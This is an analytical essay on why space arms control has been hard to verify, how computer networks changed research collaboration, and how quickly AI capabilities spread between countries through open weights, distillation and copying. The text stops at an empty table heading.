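A satellite's orbit gives some idea of its purpose. A satellite that stays above a single point on the equator is well placed to relay communications, but it could be relaying them for a bank or an army. Trackers can measure a satellite's manoeuvres without learning why the operator ordered them.

Under the Registration Convention of 1975, launching states are supposed to supply some of the missing information by reporting each object's basic orbit and "general function" to the United Nations. A government can satisfy the requirement to state a function with a phrase that would fit almost any satellite. The UN estimates that national registers cover only about 88 per cent of the objects launched, according to Our World in Data's *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026). Silverstein found that advanced space powers were among the laxest in reporting,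 and he expects little improvement because they do not want to discuss classified payloads.

Radar can find an unregistered satellite, so vague entries in the register are a bigger problem for verification than missing ones. Nuclear inspectors can compare a plant with the design its owner declared, but nobody has a corresponding right to open a satellite before launch and compare it with its entry.

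### How missiles became easier to tell from space rockets

In the early 1960s, rockets were hard to classify as either missiles or space launchers. Sending a warhead to another continent takes nearly as much speed as putting a satellite into orbit, so both superpowers built their first space launchers from missiles. Soviet engineers had designed the R-7, which launched Sputnik, to carry a nuclear warhead.

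When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, American reconnaissance satellites could already photograph Soviet launch sites. A 1962 US intelligence estimate, which Vaynman and Volpe quote, claimed to have identified the major facilities of the Soviet space programme but warned that the space and military programmes "have used the same boosters and launching facilities".

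A freeze would have limited rockets on the ground, so watching launches could not have verified it. A state could have kept building boosters for its space programme and held them ready for warheads. The United States therefore asked for extensive inspections of both missile and space-launch facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks ended without an agreement.

Over the next few years the designs diverged. Space launchers grew larger to lift heavier payloads, but they still used liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with a lot of infrastructure. Soviet forces began putting their intercontinental missiles in hardened underground silos. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two kinds of rocket apart.

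In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections. The two sides agreed to limit their long-range missile forces and to check each other by national technical means, which both understood to include reconnaissance satellites, although the texts did not name them. They also promised not to interfere with those means. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, points out that this promise gave some satellites some protection in peacetime. The promise did not stop either side from building weapons that could attack them.

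The 1971 estimate helps weigh the two explanations for SALT's success, better satellites and more distinct rockets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that its analysts distinguished missiles from space launchers by their boosters and launch facilities. But the analysts still needed satellites to see the silos. The superpowers were also approaching parity in missiles by then, which made limits more attractive to both.

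### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans putting nuclear weapons, or any other weapons of mass destruction, into orbit. It lets parties visit each other's installations on the Moon but has no verification provisions for satellites. American officials thought their own intelligence was good enough to verify compliance. Early satellites had few functions, and military satellites looked different from civilian ones and followed different orbits. A 1966 American report on Soviet "bombs in orbit" judged that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program".

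The ban was also narrow. *ASAT Arms Control* notes that it left states free to attack satellites with conventional weapons, or to build nuclear-armed interceptors that climb straight to their target without entering orbit. The United States had such interceptors on Pacific islands from 1963. Both governments had other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, so they gave up little by signing and could more easily accept an unverified ban. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence that telling satellites apart matters than it would be if either side had badly wanted bombs in orbit.

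During the 1970s spacecraft became harder to classify. Military and civilian satellites increasingly used similar orbits, and crewed spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock. A vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. American officials worried that the Soviet Union would attack satellites under cover of peaceful docking missions, while Soviet officials feared that the US Space Shuttle could drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow.

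Inspection also became more dangerous for the host. The United States was using satellites to guide precision strikes, and the Soviet armed forces depended on theirs for navigation and targeting. By the 1980s commercial satellites served shipping, logistics and surveying. In Vaynman and Volpe's framework, space technology moved from the zone with the best prospects for arms control to the one with the worst.

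### Three attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons

The United States fired a missile past one of its own satellites in 1959. Soviet forces tested an interceptor between 1968 and 1971 and again between 1976 and 1978. The second series alarmed Washington. President Carter proposed restraint in March 1977, while the Defense Department accelerated its space programmes.

American and Soviet delegations then met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna from April to June 1979. They discussed both the use and the development of anti-satellite weapons. American officials had recognised beforehand that verifying a ban "would be extremely difficult", because so many spacecraft built for other purposes could serve as weapons. The Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but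 could not find a way for the Soviet Union to verify that.

The United States regarded the Soviet interceptor as operational but had not yet tested its own, potentially more capable system. A short pause in testing would have let the Americans continue their research on the ground, but a permanent ban might have kept them behind the Soviet Union.

Vaynman and Volpe date a second failure to 1981–82, although it hardly counts as a negotiation. The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty to the UN in 1981, and the United States declined to negotiate on it. The draft banned weapons in orbit but would have let both countries keep interceptors launched from the ground or from aircraft. A second draft, in 1983, called for destroying existing anti-satellite systems without defining the term, and banned any military use of crewed spacecraft, which would have restricted the Shuttle. The Reagan administration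 refused to negotiate on that draft too.

In March 1984 the administration explained its reasons in a report to Congress. It raised two objections that closely match the detection and disclosure problems. First, it argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions were inherently capable of attacking satellites. Second, it said that inspections might help, but that the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk" to American military capabilities and to civilian uses of space.

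That is unusually direct evidence, but the administration had reasons to make a ban look unworkable. Congress had barred it from spending $19.4 million on advance procurement of an anti-satellite weapon until 45 days after it submitted a report on arms control. In the covering letter, Reagan (1984) also listed obstacles that inspectors could not have removed. For example, the United States wanted to be able to threaten Soviet satellites that could find targets for Soviet forces, and even a perfectly verifiable ban would have protected those satellites. In a later statement archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House complained that the Soviet Union had the world's only operational anti-satellite weapon, and asked Congress to let American tests resume.

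The third attempt was in 1987–89. American officials had stressed the need for on-site inspection, but they would not accept the security risks of letting Soviet inspectors examine American space systems. During the same years, the two governments agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles.

### Was it the technology or the end of détente?

Many accounts blame the failure of the 1978–79 anti-satellite talks on the collapse of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tensions in the 1970s. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the US Senate never approved the second SALT agreement, and the talks never resumed.

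Vaynman and Volpe answer that the talks had already stalled by then over how to tell weapons from peaceful spacecraft. The dates give this some support. The last round ended in Vienna on 15 June 1979 without a treaty on satellites, yet relations were good enough for Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to sign the second SALT agreement, on missiles, three days later.

According to *ASAT Arms Control*, the delegations stopped because they had gone as far as they could without consulting their governments, and they agreed on how either side could propose another round. Disputes over the technology explain why the talks had produced so little by June 1979, but the worsening relationship between the two governments better explains why neither side reconvened them.

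The failure in 1987–89 is harder to blame on bad relations, because the superpowers were signing other agreements at the time. But they disagreed over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. When broader arms talks began in Geneva in 1985, the Soviet delegation insisted that the United States end the programme first. Limits on weapons in orbit could have blocked much of the programme, so Washington had reason to resist them whether or not inspectors could have checked compliance.

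### Crowded orbits and close approaches

Space technology has since become even more integrated into civilian life. By mid-2026 nearly 15,000 operational satellites were in orbit. According to the OECD, private operators owned 88 per cent of the satellites launched in 2025, up from 23 per cent in 2010. A single operator had about 60 per cent of all active satellites. An inspection regime would therefore need to cover the spacecraft of governments and of private companies, which have trade secrets to protect.

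Armed forces also treat commercial satellites as possible targets. *The Anti-Satellite Threat* (Hathaway, Babin and Gensler, 2025) describes a Chinese simulation in which 99 satellites came close to nearly 1,400 of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites within 12 hours. The simulated Chinese satellites carried lasers and microwave devices, but they could also have been meant for reconnaissance.

Spacecraft already make close approaches to each other for many reasons. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to disrupt or destroy space systems. It describes a Russian satellite, Luch, that travelled around the high orbital belt used by communications satellites, and a Chinese experiment in the second half of 2025 that was probably a refuelling test. Britain and France have each carried out close approaches in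 cooperation with the United States, and more countries want "bodyguard" satellites to protect their own. A refuelling craft's approach and a weapon's could look much the same from a tracking station. The foundation found that states have used only non-destructive methods against space systems in wars.

The possibility of a nuclear weapon in orbit has also returned. In February 2024 the White House announced that Russia was developing an anti-satellite capability. Space policy experts said in Communications Daily's *Russian ASAT Effort Not Seen Threatening OST's Future* (2024) that other countries were unlikely to abandon the Outer Space Treaty even if Russia violated it. The treaty bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but does not cover developing one on the ground. The second SALT agreement would have banned developing systems to put such weapons into orbit, but it never came into force.

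If Russia launched such a weapon, other states would detect the rocket and track the satellite. Confirming what was inside would be much harder. Inspectors used neutron detectors on Soviet missiles from just outside the canister, far closer than any tracking station can get to a satellite. The American warning in 2024 suggests that intelligence agencies can sometimes learn of a programme before launch, but a government may be unable to publish such evidence without exposing its sources.

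### Banning a test instead of a weapon

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from the ground. Five months later the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up to their target without entering orbit. Another 37 countries had made the same pledge by early 2025, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

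The pledge covers only destructive tests, so the United States could still develop such a missile and test it without destroying anything (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2022). This limit avoids the problem that defeated the earlier talks, which was deciding which spacecraft or missile defences could double as weapons. Observers need to establish only whether somebody fired a missile and a satellite broke up.

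Silverstein explains that observers can detect an anti-satellite missile test in two ways. They can follow the missile from launch and see whether it hits anything, or they can find a broken satellite and work backwards to the missile. Neither method requires constant, precise tracking of every object, because observers mainly need to know whether a satellite is still intact. The target also helps to identify the culprit, since a state testing a weapon will probably shoot at its own satellite. A test against an old piece of debris with no clear owner would be easier to deny.

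*U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Arms Control Association, 2022) reports that the US State Department called the pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties". Silverstein is more cautious about turning it into a treaty, because most parties would depend on American data for evidence of launches. Many countries could detect the debris, but only the United States can watch for launches everywhere. It might withhold or delay its data to protect its sources, and few other countries could check its analysis.

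A ban on destructive tests by weapons already in orbit would be harder to verify. The parties would have to agree on the difference between destroying a satellite and disabling it, and to distinguish attacks from accidental collisions. States could announce repairs and refuelling in advance, so that fewer approaches looked suspicious. Gleason (2024) is more hopeful about space arms control in general and concludes that new technologies could make verification "a surmountable obstacle", though tensions between the main powers may delay serious talks for years.

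Russia and China have preferred a broader treaty. Their 2008 draft would ban weapons in space and the use or threat of force against space objects, but left verification to a later protocol. NDU Press (2024) criticises the draft and its 2014 successor for failing to define a weapon effectively. It also finds the American pledge too narrow because the pledge omits lasers, jamming, cyberattacks and weapons that approach from orbit.

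Another weakness of the moratorium is its membership. Only four countries have destroyed satellites in such tests: the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India. In 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution against the tests, but Sooi (2023) reports in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* that Russia, China and India do not support the moratorium. Most of the countries that have joined never had such a weapon, so their compliance is weak evidence that the pledge restrains anyone.

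Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour in this way for other technologies, including AI, where limits on capabilities would be too hard to verify. But others can then respond only after the damage is done, and in orbit the damage can last for decades. China's test in January 2007 produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later.

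## How did the internet lower the cost of cooperation?

Email would have reduced travel for the American and Soviet delegations to the 1978–79 anti-satellite talks, but it would not have helped either side distinguish a repair craft from a weapon.

The cost of cooperation is what partners spend on finding each other, communicating, moving results, checking promises and enforcing them. The internet made communicating and moving results far cheaper and helped somewhat with finding partners, but it did much less for checking and enforcing. It therefore helped joint work, where partners produce something together, more than mutual restraint, where each side agrees not to do something it could do alone.

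People working together can partly check each other's contributions through the work itself. A physicist whose partner has promised measurements knows by the deadline whether they have arrived, and can test them. A promise not to build a missile is harder to check, because a government that sees no missile may not know whether its rival has complied or has hidden the missile well.

Suppose a research project and an arms limit would each be worth 100 to a country and cost it 110, so it agrees to neither. Suppose a computer network then cut the cost of communicating and sending results by 80% and changed nothing else.

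| Part of the cost | Research project, before | Research project, after | Arms limit, before | Arms limit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding partners | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicating | 30 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Moving results | 40 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking promises | 15 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Enforcing promises | 15 | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 110 | 54 | 110 | 106 |

The research project is now well worth joining, while the arms limit still costs more than it is worth.

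### CERN, INTELSAT and ITER

Governments organised large joint projects long before the internet. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954. Its member states paid for accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone, and physicists travelled to Switzerland to use them. By the 1980s these physicists were struggling to share experimental information with colleagues around the world, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, a software engineer at CERN, proposed a solution that became the World Wide Web. It combined a format for pages, a system of addresses and rules for fetching a page from another computer.

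The Web therefore began as an easier way to share results within an organisation that had already overcome most of the other obstacles to cooperation. The convention had brought the partners together and committed them to paying, and the shared accelerators gave them a reason to stay.

INTELSAT, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with an agreement between the United States and a group of mostly allied countries. Members shared the cost of the satellites, and each owned and ran its own ground stations. The American company Comsat started with about 60 per cent of the votes, which later negotiations reduced to 40 per cent. American and British engineers gave seminars on how to build and run a ground station, including which reference books to keep. The station operators complained that they could not ask about their own problems, and the seminars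 became more interactive as the equipment grew more complex.

The members shared this knowledge widely, and by 1979 even the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania had INTELSAT ground stations. The United States was much more careful with launch technology, which could also be used in long-range missiles. It restricted exports of key launch components, and until 1983 all of INTELSAT's satellites went up from Florida. INTELSAT had few means of enforcing restrictions on its members, so the United States limited the spread of launchers mainly by controlling the hardware.

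*The Changing Nature of Science*, a 1995 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how teams in the United States, Europe and Japan divided the design work for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, and frequently exchanged detailed engineering analyses. It predicted that the spread of computer networks would make such decentralised design easier. Scientists had already begun to share some instruments remotely. For example, researchers in Tennessee and Scotland had controlled an electron microscope in California.

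ITER's engineers can send drawings over a network, but the project still needed a site, money and a treaty. Seven members, including the United States, China and Russia, signed an agreement in 2006 to build the reactor in southern France, and its magnets have to be shipped there.

### What happened when universities joined Bitnet

Some of the best evidence on how a computer network affects collaboration comes from before the Web. Bitnet, an early university network, offered email, mailing lists and file transfer. Three institutions had connected by the end of 1981, and 225 had by 1990. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, used these different joining dates to estimate how connecting affected collaboration.

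The study used 16,495 papers published between 1981 and 1991 in seven leading electrical engineering journals to measure collaboration among 270 American universities. In an average year, only about 13 in every 10,000 of the 36,315 possible pairs of universities published a paper together.

Comparing connected universities with unconnected ones would have been misleading, because stronger universities might both join networks earlier and collaborate more. Agrawal and Goldfarb instead compared changes over time, using the equation

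Cᵢⱼₜ = βBᵢⱼₜ + αXᵢⱼₜ + μₜ + φᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

C is 1 if universities i and j published together in year t, and 0 otherwise. B is 1 once both have Bitnet. φ captures anything permanent about the pair, such as the distance between the two campuses, and μ captures anything that affected all pairs in a given year. X covers changes in the universities, including research spending and the number of doctorates they awarded, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. β is the extra collaboration when both universities had Bitnet, compared with pairs in which one or both did not.

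Collaboration between two universities rose by about 40 per cent once both had Bitnet. A connection at only one of them made no clear difference, as one would expect if the network itself mattered, since both sides need it to exchange messages. Collaboration did not rise in the years before a pair connected, but it began to rise the year after and grew substantially over the next two years.

These checks make it less likely that improving universities joined Bitnet and began collaborating more at the same time by coincidence. They cannot rule it out, because Agrawal and Goldfarb had no differences in joining dates that were clearly unrelated to the wish to collaborate. Agrawal and Goldfarb claim only that Bitnet "facilitated" collaboration.

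The gains were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three tiers of 90 by the size of their grants from the US National Science Foundation. Collaboration between top-tier and middle-tier universities rose by 133 per cent. It also rose among middle-tier universities, but showed no clear increase among top-tier universities, even though they produced the most research.

Agrawal and Goldfarb think the most likely explanation is specialisation. A top university could win the grants and run the expensive lasers or simulators, then send data to a middle-tier university that had the skills for part of the analysis. Two top universities had less need to divide work this way. Agrawal and Goldfarb did not test this explanation directly, and they accept that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. They found a change in who took part in research, but they couldn't tell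 whether Bitnet increased the total amount, because the seven journals published a fairly constant number of papers.

Among pairs of one top-tier and one middle-tier university, the increase was several times larger when the two were close to each other, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. This suggests that email did not mainly replace travel, since distant pairs should then have gained most. Agrawal and Goldfarb also traced the careers of researchers involved in 163 of the collaborations and found that many had previously worked at the same institution, most often as professor and student. The network made it easier to work together, but researchers still seem to have found many of their partners in person.

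### Why cheaper flights still mattered

*How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) tested whether cheaper plane tickets affected who worked together in the 1990s and 2000s. They should have had little effect if the internet had made distance unimportant. The study followed American chemists before and after Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, began flying between their cities, which lowered average fares by 17 to 19 per cent.

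The main sample was 758 pairs of chemists who worked at least 200 miles apart and published together during the period. After Southwest arrived, their joint papers increased by between 30 and 110 per cent, with a central estimate of about 66 per cent. The base was small, at an average of about one joint paper per pair every nine years.

An airline might choose cities that are growing anyway, so Catalini and colleagues checked whether collaboration had been rising before the flights began, and found no sign that it had. They also found no effect when they assigned Southwest's arrival dates at random, or on routes that the airline abandoned within two years. The increase was similar when they added random pairs of chemists who had never worked together, so the choice of sample probably does not explain it.

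The cheaper flights led to more projects that used specialised equipment or combined different branches of chemistry. Collaboration also rose by about 28 per cent among mathematicians, who need little equipment, so access to equipment can't be the whole explanation. Catalini and colleagues argue that meeting in person helps people judge a new partner, build trust and exchange knowledge that is hard to write down. If so, email makes a meeting more valuable, because it lets the partners keep working together after they go home. The study supports this point about email only indirectly, because it measured the effect of fares.

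### International research since 2000

Between 2000 and 2015, the share of scientific papers with authors in two or more countries rose from 10.7 to 21.3 per cent, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Cheaper communication probably contributed, but so did other changes. Research spending grew outside the United States, more students and researchers moved abroad, and governments paid for exchanges.

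Differences between fields suggest that shared facilities matter to international collaboration. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025) reports that by 2010, almost half of American authors' papers in particle physics came from international teams, while most of their papers in nanotechnology and biotechnology had only American authors. It links this difference to particle accelerators, which exist at only a few sites. Researchers in all three fields had the internet, so cheap communication alone does not explain the difference.

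Countries differ just as much. About two-thirds of German and British research output involves foreign partners, according to Research Information's *China “reshaping global research networks”*. Ganguli and MacGarvie report that in 2023 the share was only 24 per cent for Indian papers and 25 per cent for Russian ones.

The number of joint papers can rise while their share of all papers falls, as happened in China. Clarivate, a company that indexes research, counts about 6,000 Chinese papers with foreign co-authors in 2000 and more than 163,000 in 2024, a 27-fold increase. China's total output grew even faster, from 26,200 papers to over 878,000, so the internationally co-authored share fell from about 23 to 19 per cent. China's collaboration with Britain, Germany and Australia has recovered from a dip in 2021–22, but its collaboration with the United States has not.

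### Two poles in AI research

Researchers in the United States and China publish more AI papers together than they used to, and since 2008 they have published more together than researchers in any other two countries. But in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) conclude that the two countries have been moving apart since the 2000s. The researchers studied nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that US–China collaboration had grown more slowly than the countries' overall levels of international collaboration would predict.

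Raw counts of joint papers can mislead because countries that publish a lot collaborate often with almost everyone. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italian colleagues and 52 with Tunisian ones. But France accounted for almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's international collaborations and about 5 per cent of Italy's, so it was a more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy.

To allow for this, Gallo and colleagues built a random baseline. For each year they generated 500 artificial networks of countries. In these networks, each country had on average the same number of partner countries and joint papers as in reality, but who worked with whom was otherwise random. They then calculated a score for each pair of countries:

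z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

Suppose the random networks give two countries an average of 1,000 joint papers, with a standard deviation of 200. If the countries wrote 700, their score is −1.5, which means they worked together less than expected from their general level of collaboration. The score for the United States and China was negative and fell further between 2000 and 2021. Their citations of each other's work showed the same pattern.

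Britain and Germany grew closer to the United States and further from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew closer to China and further from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both. The main US–China result held up under two other ways of building the baseline, although a few other countries changed groups.

Whether rivalry caused the separation is less clear. The baseline does not account for language, distance or research specialities. The most productive European countries are also moving apart by the same measure, even though they share many institutions and funding programmes. Large research countries may have more good partners at home. The separation also began well before the China Initiative of 2018–22, under which the US government investigated researchers with links to China, so that programme cannot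 explain all of it. The study does show that cheap communication was not enough to make American and Chinese AI research more integrated relative to the rest of the world.

### Why files are harder to control than materials

A design or a software file is a non-rival good, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others, whereas a state that gives away a kilogram of plutonium has a kilogram less. This helps explain why networks were so useful for joint research. A team can send a dataset to a hundred partners for little more than the cost of sending it to one, and it still has the original.

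But the connections that make authorised sharing easier also make theft easier. The roughly 10,000 pages that Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project would be about 30 megabytes of plain text, at 3,000 characters a page. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry them in about a quarter of a second, and a 200-gigabyte file of AI model weights in about 27 minutes.

Nuclear-style accounting would not catch the theft, because copying the file leaves the original in place. The owner can log who opened or transferred the file, but a foreign inspector would have to trust those logs or examine the computers that produced them. Examining the computers could expose many other secrets stored on them.

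Copying also makes a violation harder to reverse. A state can ship enriched uranium abroad or dilute it while inspectors watch. It can also delete a file in front of them, but it can't easily prove that no other copy exists.

But a file does not contain everything its user needs. Ganguli and MacGarvie open their paper with J. Robert Oppenheimer's remark that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person." The air-fare study also supports this, and even the Soviet scientists who received the Manhattan Project documents had to check and adapt them. A stolen file is most useful to people who already have the skills and equipment to use it, which also affects how quickly AI capabilities spread.

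Fear of leaks can also end legitimate cooperation. Between 1994 and 1999, American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and built a demonstration facility in Beijing. Officials approved the topics in advance, and the American side checked visitors' backgrounds and restricted where they could go. In 1999 a US congressional report alleged that the exchanges had enabled widespread espionage, and the programme ended. Many of the report's main claims did not stand up to later scrutiny.

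### How open data made some monitoring cheaper

The internet has made checking easier when the evidence can be published. In the late 1990s the United States held an open competition for a new encryption standard, and cryptographers around the world looked for weaknesses in the candidate designs. They did not have to rely on a government's assurance that the winner was sound. This works when the owner of a design wants others to examine it, but a state that is secretly breaking a promise will not publish the evidence.

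Satellite images can provide evidence about a state without its consent. In the mid-1990s NASA was building a system to distribute its observations of the Earth's land, oceans and atmosphere for environmental research. *The Changing Nature of Science* reports that the system could have more than 10,000 physical scientists and as many as 200,000 other researchers as regular users. Open archives like this also let people study the Earth's surface without paying for a satellite. Companies now sell much sharper images, so private researchers and governments without reconnaissance satellites can look for military construction.

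In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite images to identify about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in north-western China. The method suited the silos because they were large, took months to build and followed a regular pattern. Analysts can look for large AI data centres in a similar way, but satellite images cannot show who has copied a file.

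Public images also help when other governments distrust a claim from one country's intelligence services, because anyone can buy images of the same place and check the claim. However, the companies that sell them need government licences and may face restrictions on what they can release. At Yumen, the images showed the construction but not how many silos would eventually hold missiles. China had not promised to limit its silos, so other governments learned about the construction but had no violation to act on.

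## How quickly does an AI capability spread between countries?

An AI capability can spread to another country in three ways. People there can gain access to a model that has it, and a model file can cross a border in minutes. A developer there can replicate it by building a comparable model. Developers have recently needed months to match a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Firms and armed forces there can also adopt the capability, meaning they put it to productive use. Economies have usually taken years to absorb a new general-purpose technology.

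### Routes across a border

A published paper can describe how a model works and how its developers trained it, but it usually leaves out much of the trial and error, and readers have to find their own data and chips. Rivals can also learn from a finished product that the research is worth paying for. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives two examples of how fast others can follow. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories produced their own versions within months, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked.

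Researchers who change employers take knowledge that papers omit, such as which experiments failed, but they normally leave the model weights and computers behind. Researchers move in both directions between the United States and China, but most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Epoch AI suspects that pay is part of the reason. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

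With paid remote access, a customer sends requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's computers. A country can gain a capability this way on the day of release without owning any AI chips. However, the developer keeps the weights and can monitor requests, refuse them or close the account.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer with only remote access to a stronger "teacher" model can use this method to train a "student" model, which they keep even if that access ends. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. This trains the student to imitate the teacher's solutions, and the developer doesn't need to see the teacher's weights.

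Distillation can take very little compute, but only for a developer that already has a capable model to train or can download one. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on that much text would take about 6 × 14 billion × 4 billion, or 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba had already used 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Qwen2.5-14B, nearly 5,000 times as much.

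A distilled model also tends to perform worse than the model whose outputs it was trained on. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 14 billion weights scored 69.7 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do better on particular tests than they do in general. Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation might cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold. Developers would probably still need large-scale training by trial and error to teach a model to reason across many kinds of task.

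Open weights give recipients the whole trained model, which they can run and modify as they like. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on the agency's own cloud servers. Recipients don't get the means to make the next model, however. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with full details of the training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

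A thief can take the same file, and possibly the training code and data too. The stolen model starts to fall behind as soon as the owner trains a better one. Published comparisons provide little evidence about theft, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it out of public tests.

### Copying a model with a trillion weights

Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, which is another name for its weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1.05 terabytes. A byte is eight bits, so a line that carries 10 gigabits per second would move the file in

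1.05 × 10¹² × 8 / 10¹⁰ = 840 seconds

or 14 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 23 hours.

Developers already publish models larger than this. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot stores many of these parameters at less than one byte each, so the file is about 1.56 terabytes and would take 21 minutes to transfer on the faster line. Moonshot later released the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same week that the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

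Running the file is harder than copying it. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more specialised AI chips. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and more for heavy use. If each chip drew a kilowatt, 64 would need 64 kilowatts before cooling. A government or a large company can afford this, but Mozilla describes such a model as open yet says most people who have it can't run it. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. On Mozilla's chosen general index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

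The recipient also needs engineers to keep the system working and its own data to adapt the model to local tasks. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes that an organisation running an open model takes on the security, updates and legal compliance that a closed provider would handle.

Building a comparable model requires far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would take about 28 days to complete that training run. Developers also need compute for experiments, and Epoch AI finds that Z.ai and another Chinese company, MiniMax, use much more for experiments than for final training runs.

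### How far open models trail the frontier

The time that open-weight models take to match closed ones is the best-measured part of AI diffusion. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. For each day in the period, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the time between the two dates.

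The result depends heavily on the meaning of "significantly". The analysts recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the earlier model in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. When they required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. By the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the margins of error overlap so much that the looser test may treat the two models as level.

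The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber capabilities. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. It also tested the models on simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

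AISI gives four to seven months as the lag for both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but this is generous to DeepSeek. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the 32-step network, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not at the cyber frontier even then. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

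Others have measured this differently. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro before it tested GLM-5.2. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For each major open model, the engineer Sebastian Raschka counts the days since a publicly released closed model first reached the same score. He uses one fixed version of a general index so that changes to the test do not distort the comparison. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his results up to December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent estimate for cyber capabilities, from October 2026.

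| Source | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
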